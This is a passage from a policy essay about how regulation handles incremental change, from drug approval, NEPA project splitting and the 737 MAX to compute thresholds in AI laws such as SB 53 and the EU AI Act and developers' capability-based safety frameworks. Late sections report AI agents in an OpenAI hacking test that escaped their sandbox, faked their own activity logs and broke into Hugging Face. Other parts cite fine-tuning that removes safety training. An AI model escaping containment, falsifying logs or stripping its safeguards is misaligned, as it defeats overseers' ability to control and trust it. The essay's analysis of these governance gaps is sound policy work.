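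Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all the shortfall to the law. If it had mainly kept out useless drugs, doctors should have been more satisfied with drugs introduced after 1962, and sales of those drugs should have held up better once doctors had tried them. He found little sign of either. He estimated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

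Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. The productivity of drug research fell steeply in both countries but much further in the United States, so regulation probably explains a substantial part of the American decline.

Peltzman's measure of benefit is easier to attack, because it relies on doctors to discover through practice which drugs work. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. One doctor's experience is a poor substitute for a trial when a patient would have recovered anyway or the disease comes and goes.

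The study still identifies a real harm that is easy to overlook. Patients injured by a bad drug can sue or testify to Congress, but those who die because a good drug arrived three years late usually have no idea that it would have helped. Officials so have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, and a history based on scandals leaves out the people harmed by delay. Part of that harm came from a shortage of reviewers, not from the requirement itself. From 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and reviews became much faster without a return to the rules of 1961.

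### The ban on splitting projects

Under a cumulation rule, regulators add up small changes and assess the total, so most steps can proceed with little scrutiny. This is a more targeted remedy than reviewing every step in full. AI laws need something similar to deal with repeated changes to one model.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency can write a shorter assessment if the effects are not significant. A builder could therefore try to avoid the full statement by dividing a long road into ten short ones.

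In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, issued a regulation telling agencies to consider whether an action was related to others that were insignificant individually but significant together. The regulation, reprinted in CEQ's *§ 1508.27 Significantly* (2015), also barred anyone from avoiding a finding of significance for an action by "breaking it down into small component parts".

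A pipeline in the north-eastern United States shows how the ban worked. Tennessee Gas upgraded 200 continuous miles of its "300 Line" through four projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) assessed one of them, the Northeast Project, without considering the other three. FERC argued that this was justified because each project measurably increased the pipeline's capacity, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (2014). A federal appeals court ruled that FERC had unlawfully split the review and had failed to analyse the cumulative effects in any meaningful way, according to Justia's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al. v. FERC* (2014). Courthouse News reported that the company had completed the whole upgrade the year before, so the ruling could correct the environmental review but do little to protect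 the forest.

### What survived the changes of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had based its National Environmental Policy Act regulations. The CEQ concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies, and removed all of these regulations, effective that April. They included the government-wide ban on splitting projects. The CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final.

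The Supreme Court narrowed the law in May 2025, in a case about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal railway board for not studying the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed that decision 8–0, holding that the board did not have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025).

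The court left an exception, which the American Bar Association's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term* quotes. Courts may still require a joint review of projects so interrelated, and so close in time and place, that they amount to one project within the agency's authority. The four stages of the 300 Line might well qualify. But Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* (2025) points out that courts must defer to the agency's judgement of whether two projects are linked closely enough.

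Later rulings show how much that deference matters. In September 2025, the court that had decided the 300 Line case considered a 32-mile pipeline built to supply a new gas turbine at a power plant. It held that FERC did not have to review the two together because FERC has no authority over power plants (Environmental Law Reporter, *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, 2025). One judge declined to join that part of the opinion (National Law Review, *The D.C. Circuit Recognizes Seven County's Abrogation of Sabal Trail*, 2025). Another appeals court let FERC review a pipeline expansion without including compressor replacements it had already approved. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes that case as an example of the "manageable line" that agencies may now draw. This second ruling is more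 worrying for a cumulation rule because it means an agency can approve both steps and still not have to add them up.

Individual agencies have kept parts of the old ban. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) reports that the department's rules on "connected actions" largely follow the 1978 version. But they are now in a handbook, which officials can rewrite more easily than a regulation. The Department of the Interior (2026) defended the move as a way to stay flexible while the law is changing. Some commenters wanted regulations back because a handbook is harder to enforce.

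Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, warns that agencies can now divide a development by jurisdiction instead of by mile. If one agency permits the pipeline, another the wells and a state the refinery, each can ignore the rest. Defenders of the changes reasonably reply that environmental statements had become extremely long and slow to produce, partly because agencies feared losing in court, and that a railway board can't do much about an oil refinery. A cumulation rule also has to stop somewhere, or every project would need a study of the whole economy. But the wells and the refinery affect the same air, so a total that includes only what one agency controls is a poor measure of harm, even if it helps assign responsibility.

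The old ban was meant to secure the second condition by measuring all the parts of a project against the land as it was before the first part. It mattered because the fourth condition often fails in construction.

### Australia's three-year total

Competition law has the same problem with companies that buy many small rivals. A chain that acquires one local clinic hardly affects competition, but after thirty purchases it may control a whole city's market. Since January 1, 2026, Australia has required companies to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of mergers above certain sizes and wait for approval or a waiver. According to the ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*, a group with at least A$500 million in Australian revenue must normally notify if the target's revenue is at least A$10 million.

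The regime also has a rule for what it calls creeping or serial acquisitions. If purchases over the past three years mainly involved the same or substitutable goods or services, the ACCC adds up their revenue and applies the A$10 million threshold to the total. For smaller buyers, the cumulative threshold is A$50 million if the merging companies have at least A$200 million in combined revenue.

Suppose a group with A$600 million in revenue buys veterinary clinics that each earn A$3 million. No single purchase would need notification on its own, but the fourth within three years brings the clinics' combined revenue to A$12 million.

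The rule is fairly easy to apply because a buyer knows what it has bought, but it leaves gaps. The total generally excludes purchases with Australian revenue below A$2 million, so the group could buy any number of clinics with revenue of A$1.9 million each. It could also buy one clinic with revenue of A$3 million every 14 months, never exceed A$9 million in any three years, and own 17 of them after two decades. The three-year window is still a moving baseline, though it moves much more slowly than one that looks only at the last purchase. The government required the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths to give notice of every supermarket business they buy, whatever its size.

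Notification leads only to a review, so catching a harmless purchase does limited damage, though the number of reviews could still become a burden. Gilbert + Tobin's *New merger regime first quarter insights* (2026) counted 158 notifications and waiver applications in the first three months. It is too early to know whether the cumulative test catches mergers that would have reduced competition. Ashurst expects a statutory review of the thresholds in January 2029.

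The rule makes up for weaknesses in the first two conditions, since the effect of one purchase on prices may be too small to see and the last purchase is a poor baseline. It also applies before a purchase is completed, which matters because a regulator can't easily separate two businesses once they have merged their staff and customers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had a rule for products that change step by step, but the rule failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Before an airliner can enter service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply to amend the certificate instead of applying for a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, the parts that change, and any parts affected by the change, must normally meet current safety standards, while unaffected parts can stay under the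 old ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception if meeting a current standard would add little to safety or be impractical.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. Boeing brought out a second generation in the 1980s and a third, called the Next Generation, in the 1990s. The FAA certified the fourth, the MAX, in March 2017. It approved each later generation by amending the original certificate. This saved Boeing money, and it also saved airlines money because pilots who already flew the 737 needed little new training.

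The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher because the 1960s airframe sits close to the ground. In some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail stabiliser to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it needed to move the stabiliser about four times as far.

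On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. According to DW, investigators suspected that in each case a single faulty sensor had indicated that the plane was about to stall, causing the MCAS software to force the nose down repeatedly. Regulators grounded the MAX around the world.

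The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots respond.

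The sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air, and Boeing had carried that sensing system over from the previous generation. MCAS did not alter the system, so under the rule it was neither changed nor affected by a change, even though it now fed data to software that could push the nose down. The experts therefore recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". An old part can become dangerous if a new part relies on it in a new way, and comparing the old part with its earlier version will not reveal that danger.

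The rule also had no test for when a design had become too old to keep amending. The FAA's guidance on when a manufacturer needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or new pilot duties as substantial. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA staff did not doubt that the MAX qualified as a version of the 737. Boeing submitted its evidence change by change, and most of the failure analyses covered one system at a time.

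Amending certificates can be a reasonable practice. Earlier generations of the 737 flew for decades with a good safety record, and in the five years before the review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilots and engineers benefit from a design they know well. A new design with a new certificate might also have repeated mistakes that engineers had already fixed in the old one.

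The third condition failed most clearly, because a modest software change meant that one faulty sensor could endanger the whole aircraft. The baseline was also poor, because regulators compared each part with its predecessor, and some standards for unchanged parts dated from the 1960s. The harm did become visible before the second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots, but it let the MAX keep flying, and another crash followed four months later. Although airlines could ground the planes and Boeing could rewrite the software, the deaths were irreversible.

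Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command, and told the agency to begin revising the Changed Product Rule so that it would consider the aircraft as a whole. Starting December 27, 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner, even one based on an old design, without an up-to-date system for alerting the crew to faults. Two versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were not ready by then. Congress exempted them days after the deadline, on the condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

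## How do compute-based triggers work, and what do they miss?

Most laws that put the strongest AI models under special oversight identify them by training compute. This avoids the problem of the moving baseline. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is above a threshold of 10^26 even if it closely resembles the model before it, so its developer can't avoid oversight by calling it an ordinary step. But compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, because the amount needed to produce a dangerous model keeps changing.

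### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that it reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

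Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of California's 10^26.

An analyst can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Meta reported using about 31 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train this model. At the chip's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above California's threshold. The real total was about a third of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. A legal threshold therefore has to be based on operations performed, as California's is, rather than on chip capacity.

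The formula is easy to misapply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning further complicates the estimate because the model has to generate many trial answers to learn from.

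Whether a model close to a threshold is covered can also depend on which work counts toward its compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two published sets of guidelines on this, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and one in draft from the European Commission. The paper agrees with the Forum that developers should leave out resources openly available to everyone, and with the Commission that they should include any "teacher" model whose outputs they used to train a smaller one, as well as the computing used to select training data.

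### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Other test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (President Trump revoked it in January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can add or release individual models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
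| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's law inspired the other two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that rules of this kind have largely converged on what developers must do but still differ on which models they cover, with American bills often setting a high compute threshold.

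The European threshold works as a presumption. The developer of a model above 10^25 can argue that it does not pose the risks the law is about, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 that does. California has no such procedure. SB 53 uses its threshold to define "frontier model", so a model below 10^26 is not one, whatever it can do.

California legislators narrowed that definition before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most duties apply only to companies that meet both tests, and cites outside estimates that only a few models were then above 10^26. A smaller company that trains such a model still has to publish basic information about it and report critical incidents.

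### Counting later changes

If a law counted each round of training separately, a developer could stay below any compute threshold by training in small rounds. A pipeline company could once hope to avoid a full environmental study in a similar way, by building in stages.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and another 1.5 × 10^25 on an update six months later. The update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the law now covers the model. Unlike Australia's cumulation rule for mergers, this one has no time limit.

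A compute threshold works less well when different companies carry out the training steps. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. If one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^26. On a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used more than 10^26 on its own. An advantage of this definition is that it spares a small firm that lightly adapts another company's huge model.

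An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for adapted models. According to another California Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

The EU uses a fraction instead of a fixed amount. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class. Everything the original developer does to its own model counts towards that model's total.

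A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute has the moving baseline problem again if each company treats the model it received as the original. Three companies in turn could each add 30% to the compute used so far without reaching a one-third threshold, but the last model would have taken 2.2 times as much compute as the first.

Very few modifications use anywhere near a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens, which is generous for a specialised use, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or one part in 15,600 of the original training. That can be more than enough to remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Compute is a tolerable proxy for how much a model has learned from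 scratch, but a very poor one for how much a modification has changed its behaviour.

SB 53 has a second test that might catch such changes. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. But large developers state in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they can use the continuity argument here too. A company that releases an update every few weeks could judge each one insubstantial, and the law does not require it to compare the latest version with the last one it reported on.

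### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute for practical advantages that the alternatives lack. A developer can calculate it cheaply before training begins, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and reducing it to escape regulation normally means accepting a weaker model. They recommend using compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and think evaluations of those models should determine which safeguards are necessary. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach a similar view by considering legal design. With an objective number, developers can know in advance whether a law applies to them, and regulators can act before a model is in use.

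REACH similarly uses tonnage to decide who must test a chemical before anyone knows how hazardous it is. SB 53 also uses the early warning, covering developers as soon as they start a training run that they intend to take past the threshold.

A compute threshold also protects small developers, because training runs large enough to reach it are expensive. An H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost $14 million. Few start-ups can spend $140 million on a run, though a well-funded one could spend $14 million. Both costs fall as chips improve.

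Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds against people who would rather measure danger directly. It argues that without some filter, every new model would need costly safety tests that only the largest companies could afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are known only after release. The article proposes testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those that turn out to be dangerous, so a harmless model would face only some unnecessary tests.

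All of this concerns models that a threshold catches unnecessarily. It does much less to address the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and never gets the tests that would reveal the danger. In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

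### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose some dangerous skill took exactly 10^26 operations to produce in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. After *t* months, it would take

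10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8)

By December 2026 the compute needed to produce the skill comes to about 3 × 10^25, less than a third of the amount that would bring a developer's model under the law. By December 2027 it falls to 10^25. The range is wide enough to matter to anyone planning a law, since the tenfold fall takes 17 months at the fast end and almost four years at the slow end. The data stop in 2023, and recent evidence suggests that the fast end is the more prudent assumption.

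Individual models can be far from the average. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the standard tests that DeepSeek reported, using less than a tenth of the training compute. Five months of general progress can't explain a gap that large. Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design for Llama that used every parameter for every token. Still, by pretraining compute alone, the EU's threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3.

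Whether a legislature should respond by lowering its threshold depends on what the threshold is for. *Transformer* leaves this open in a footnote. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models, so they can be examined for skills no model has had before, should rise as developers train larger ones. Keeping watch on a skill already known to be dangerous requires a threshold that falls as the skill takes less compute to produce, so a single number can't serve both aims. SB 53 has the first aim. In the bill's findings, the legislature states that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and leaves that to later legislation.

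### Distillation and computing after training

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work in January 2025, when it published its reasoning model R1. It used about 800,000 training examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, to fine-tune smaller models, including one with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with a long course of reinforcement learning, which took more compute, the model solved 47%.

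Compute rules can handle distillation if they count some of the teacher model's compute, as the Commission's draft guidelines did. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, instead covered a student distilled from a frontier model if the student's training cost more than $5 million. SB 53 lists the original training run and later modifications but does not mention a teacher's compute. Even a rule that counts the teacher's compute will be hard to apply when the student's developer got the answers by querying a rival's product, because that developer does not know how much compute the rival used.

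A third gap is the computing a model uses after training, which doesn't count toward training compute. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B would be enough for it to write about 47 trillion tokens. How a user spends that computing makes a large difference. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers uses a hundred times as much as one that writes 100, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem.

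*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between training compute and computing at the time of use in mathematics. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, giving it more time could make it outperform a model 14 times its size for the same total computing. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better. Extra computing at the time of use can therefore replace part of the training, but only where the model already has some grasp of the task. *Transformer* conceded in 2024 that reasoning models weakened the case for using training compute, and suggested that regulators could also count reinforcement learning or computing at the time of use. Reinforcement learning is easy to include, and SB 53 does include it. Computing at the time of use depends on what customers do later, so it has no natural total and can't be known in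 advance, as training compute can.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some used considerably less. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

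The figure includes post-training, so it avoids the obvious loophole of counting only pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays this clarification from McCandlish, and SB 53 counts compute the same way. The post adds that the figure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about using pretraining loss as a limit.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and guesses that several of its Opus models used less. If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company. But the duty to publish a risk assessment with each release applies only to frontier models, so many of the Claude models people use every day would fall outside it. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but the law would not require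 a less willing developer with equally efficient methods to do so.

The disclosure also weakens one of the main arguments for using compute, that it is easy to verify. A developer can measure its own compute, and a cloud provider can estimate an upper limit, but analysts who tried to estimate Anthropic's from outside apparently got it wrong. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. SB 53 requires a public report for each new model, which must list details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Publishing each model's training compute would at least show which models the law covers.

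Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate others, though Anthropic admits it can't see its rivals' numbers.

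Lowering the threshold would help, and the revenue test would spare small companies the cost. But algorithms keep improving, so the benefit would be temporary. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets a little over two years of progress. If it halves every five months, the cut offsets less than a year and a half. The lower threshold would also cover some weak models. Llama 3.1 405B would count as a frontier model, although far better models have since overtaken it. McCandlish himself argued that regulators should look beyond the size of a single training run, to what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

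Another remedy is to regulate developers instead of individual models. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. This would cover a company with ten efficient models, each below 10^26 operations, because of what it spends on all of them. It would also reduce the incentive to stay just under the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that developers will hold training runs slightly below 10^26 or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Limiting training runs is plausible, since a developer that planned to use 1.02 × 10^26 operations could drop 2% and lose almost nothing. Staying under the revenue limit is harder than it sounds because SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. A spending trigger would, however, miss a small firm that distils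 a powerful model cheaply.

### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and outside investigators said that in the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal test of hacking skill escaped their isolated environment, faked parts of their own activity logs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

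It would be easy to take this for the compute threshold. McCandlish seems to have done so, since IT之家 reports him as saying that reliance on 10^26 had left the incident outside regulation. The text of the law points to a different clause, the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
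2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

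Nobody has reported that the break-in hurt anyone or did damage on that scale, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer to applying. KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that faked logs met the first half of the clause. The state would still have had to show that the logs demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a vague and high standard.

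The compute threshold might have been a second obstacle. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents that involve models below 10^26, and OpenAI has not said how much compute went into the models concerned. But even if they were all far above the threshold, the incident would not have met the definition, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26, so if Wiener is right, the two bills differed in what they required of developers above it.

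SB 53's whistleblower provisions already cover models below the compute threshold, because their definition of catastrophic risk includes general-purpose models of any size. Once a company counts as a frontier developer, it can't punish safety staff for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models. The legislature could widen incident reporting in the same way without changing the threshold.

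That August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's review

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and release, and expand incident reporting. It would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

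Those headline recommendations would make the 10^26 threshold matter less, though none replaces it with another number. If baseline standards really apply to all AI companies, a developer could no longer avoid them by training efficiently. Wider incident reporting would address the clause that left the Hugging Face break-in unreported. The drawback, as *Transformer* warned, is that independent testing at every stage would be a heavy burden for a start-up whose models pose little danger. Legislators would probably need some filter to decide which developers face the full requirements, and compute is still the easiest to apply before a model exists.

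SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including the compute threshold. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. But the definitions are also supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and Anthropic says some of those now take less than 10^26 operations to train.

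The department can only recommend changes to the compute threshold. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make some adjustments by regulation, but legislators removed that power, so changing the threshold requires a new act. If legislators took eight years to change it, as Minnesota's did with their mortgage threshold, and the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, that compute would fall by a factor of about 4,000 in the meantime.

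## How do capability-based triggers work, and what do they miss?

A capability-based trigger applies to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of how efficiently it was trained. Most of these triggers are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie stronger safeguards to stated capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

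### From a stated harm to safeguards

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* starts from the harm that a chemical or biological weapon could do, then names a capability that would make that harm more likely. A model crosses the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide the work.

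Nobody can test either capability directly without making a weapon, so testers use substitutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists automated tests, two "uplift trials" and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares the results of people who work with the model and people who work without it. One of the trials covered virology protocols, which are written laboratory procedures. A trial like this can understate the danger, but it can also overstate it, because someone who can write a good protocol may still fail to carry it out.

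The next step is to add a margin for error, because a model may be more capable than its tests suggest and will probably improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Tests were supposed to give a warning while models were still that far below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict one with confidence, and it dropped the number (Anthropic, 2026).

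Since then, developers have mostly built in the margin by adding safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model could give that much help with weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI did something similar for hacking. After a few days of test results on a forthcoming model called Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

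Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having crossed CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Crossing CB-1 calls for classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic has since strengthened part of this by building an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons classifiers, which it finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

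Safeguards can still fail after a company correctly decides that a model needs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and later raised its assessment of this risk. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger, but the company had already decided that these models needed the filters.

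### Three versions of one threshold

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

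Anthropic and OpenAI describe the user's skill, whereas Google describes the user's resources. Google's version is also the closest to the harm itself, which makes it harder to test because expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do.

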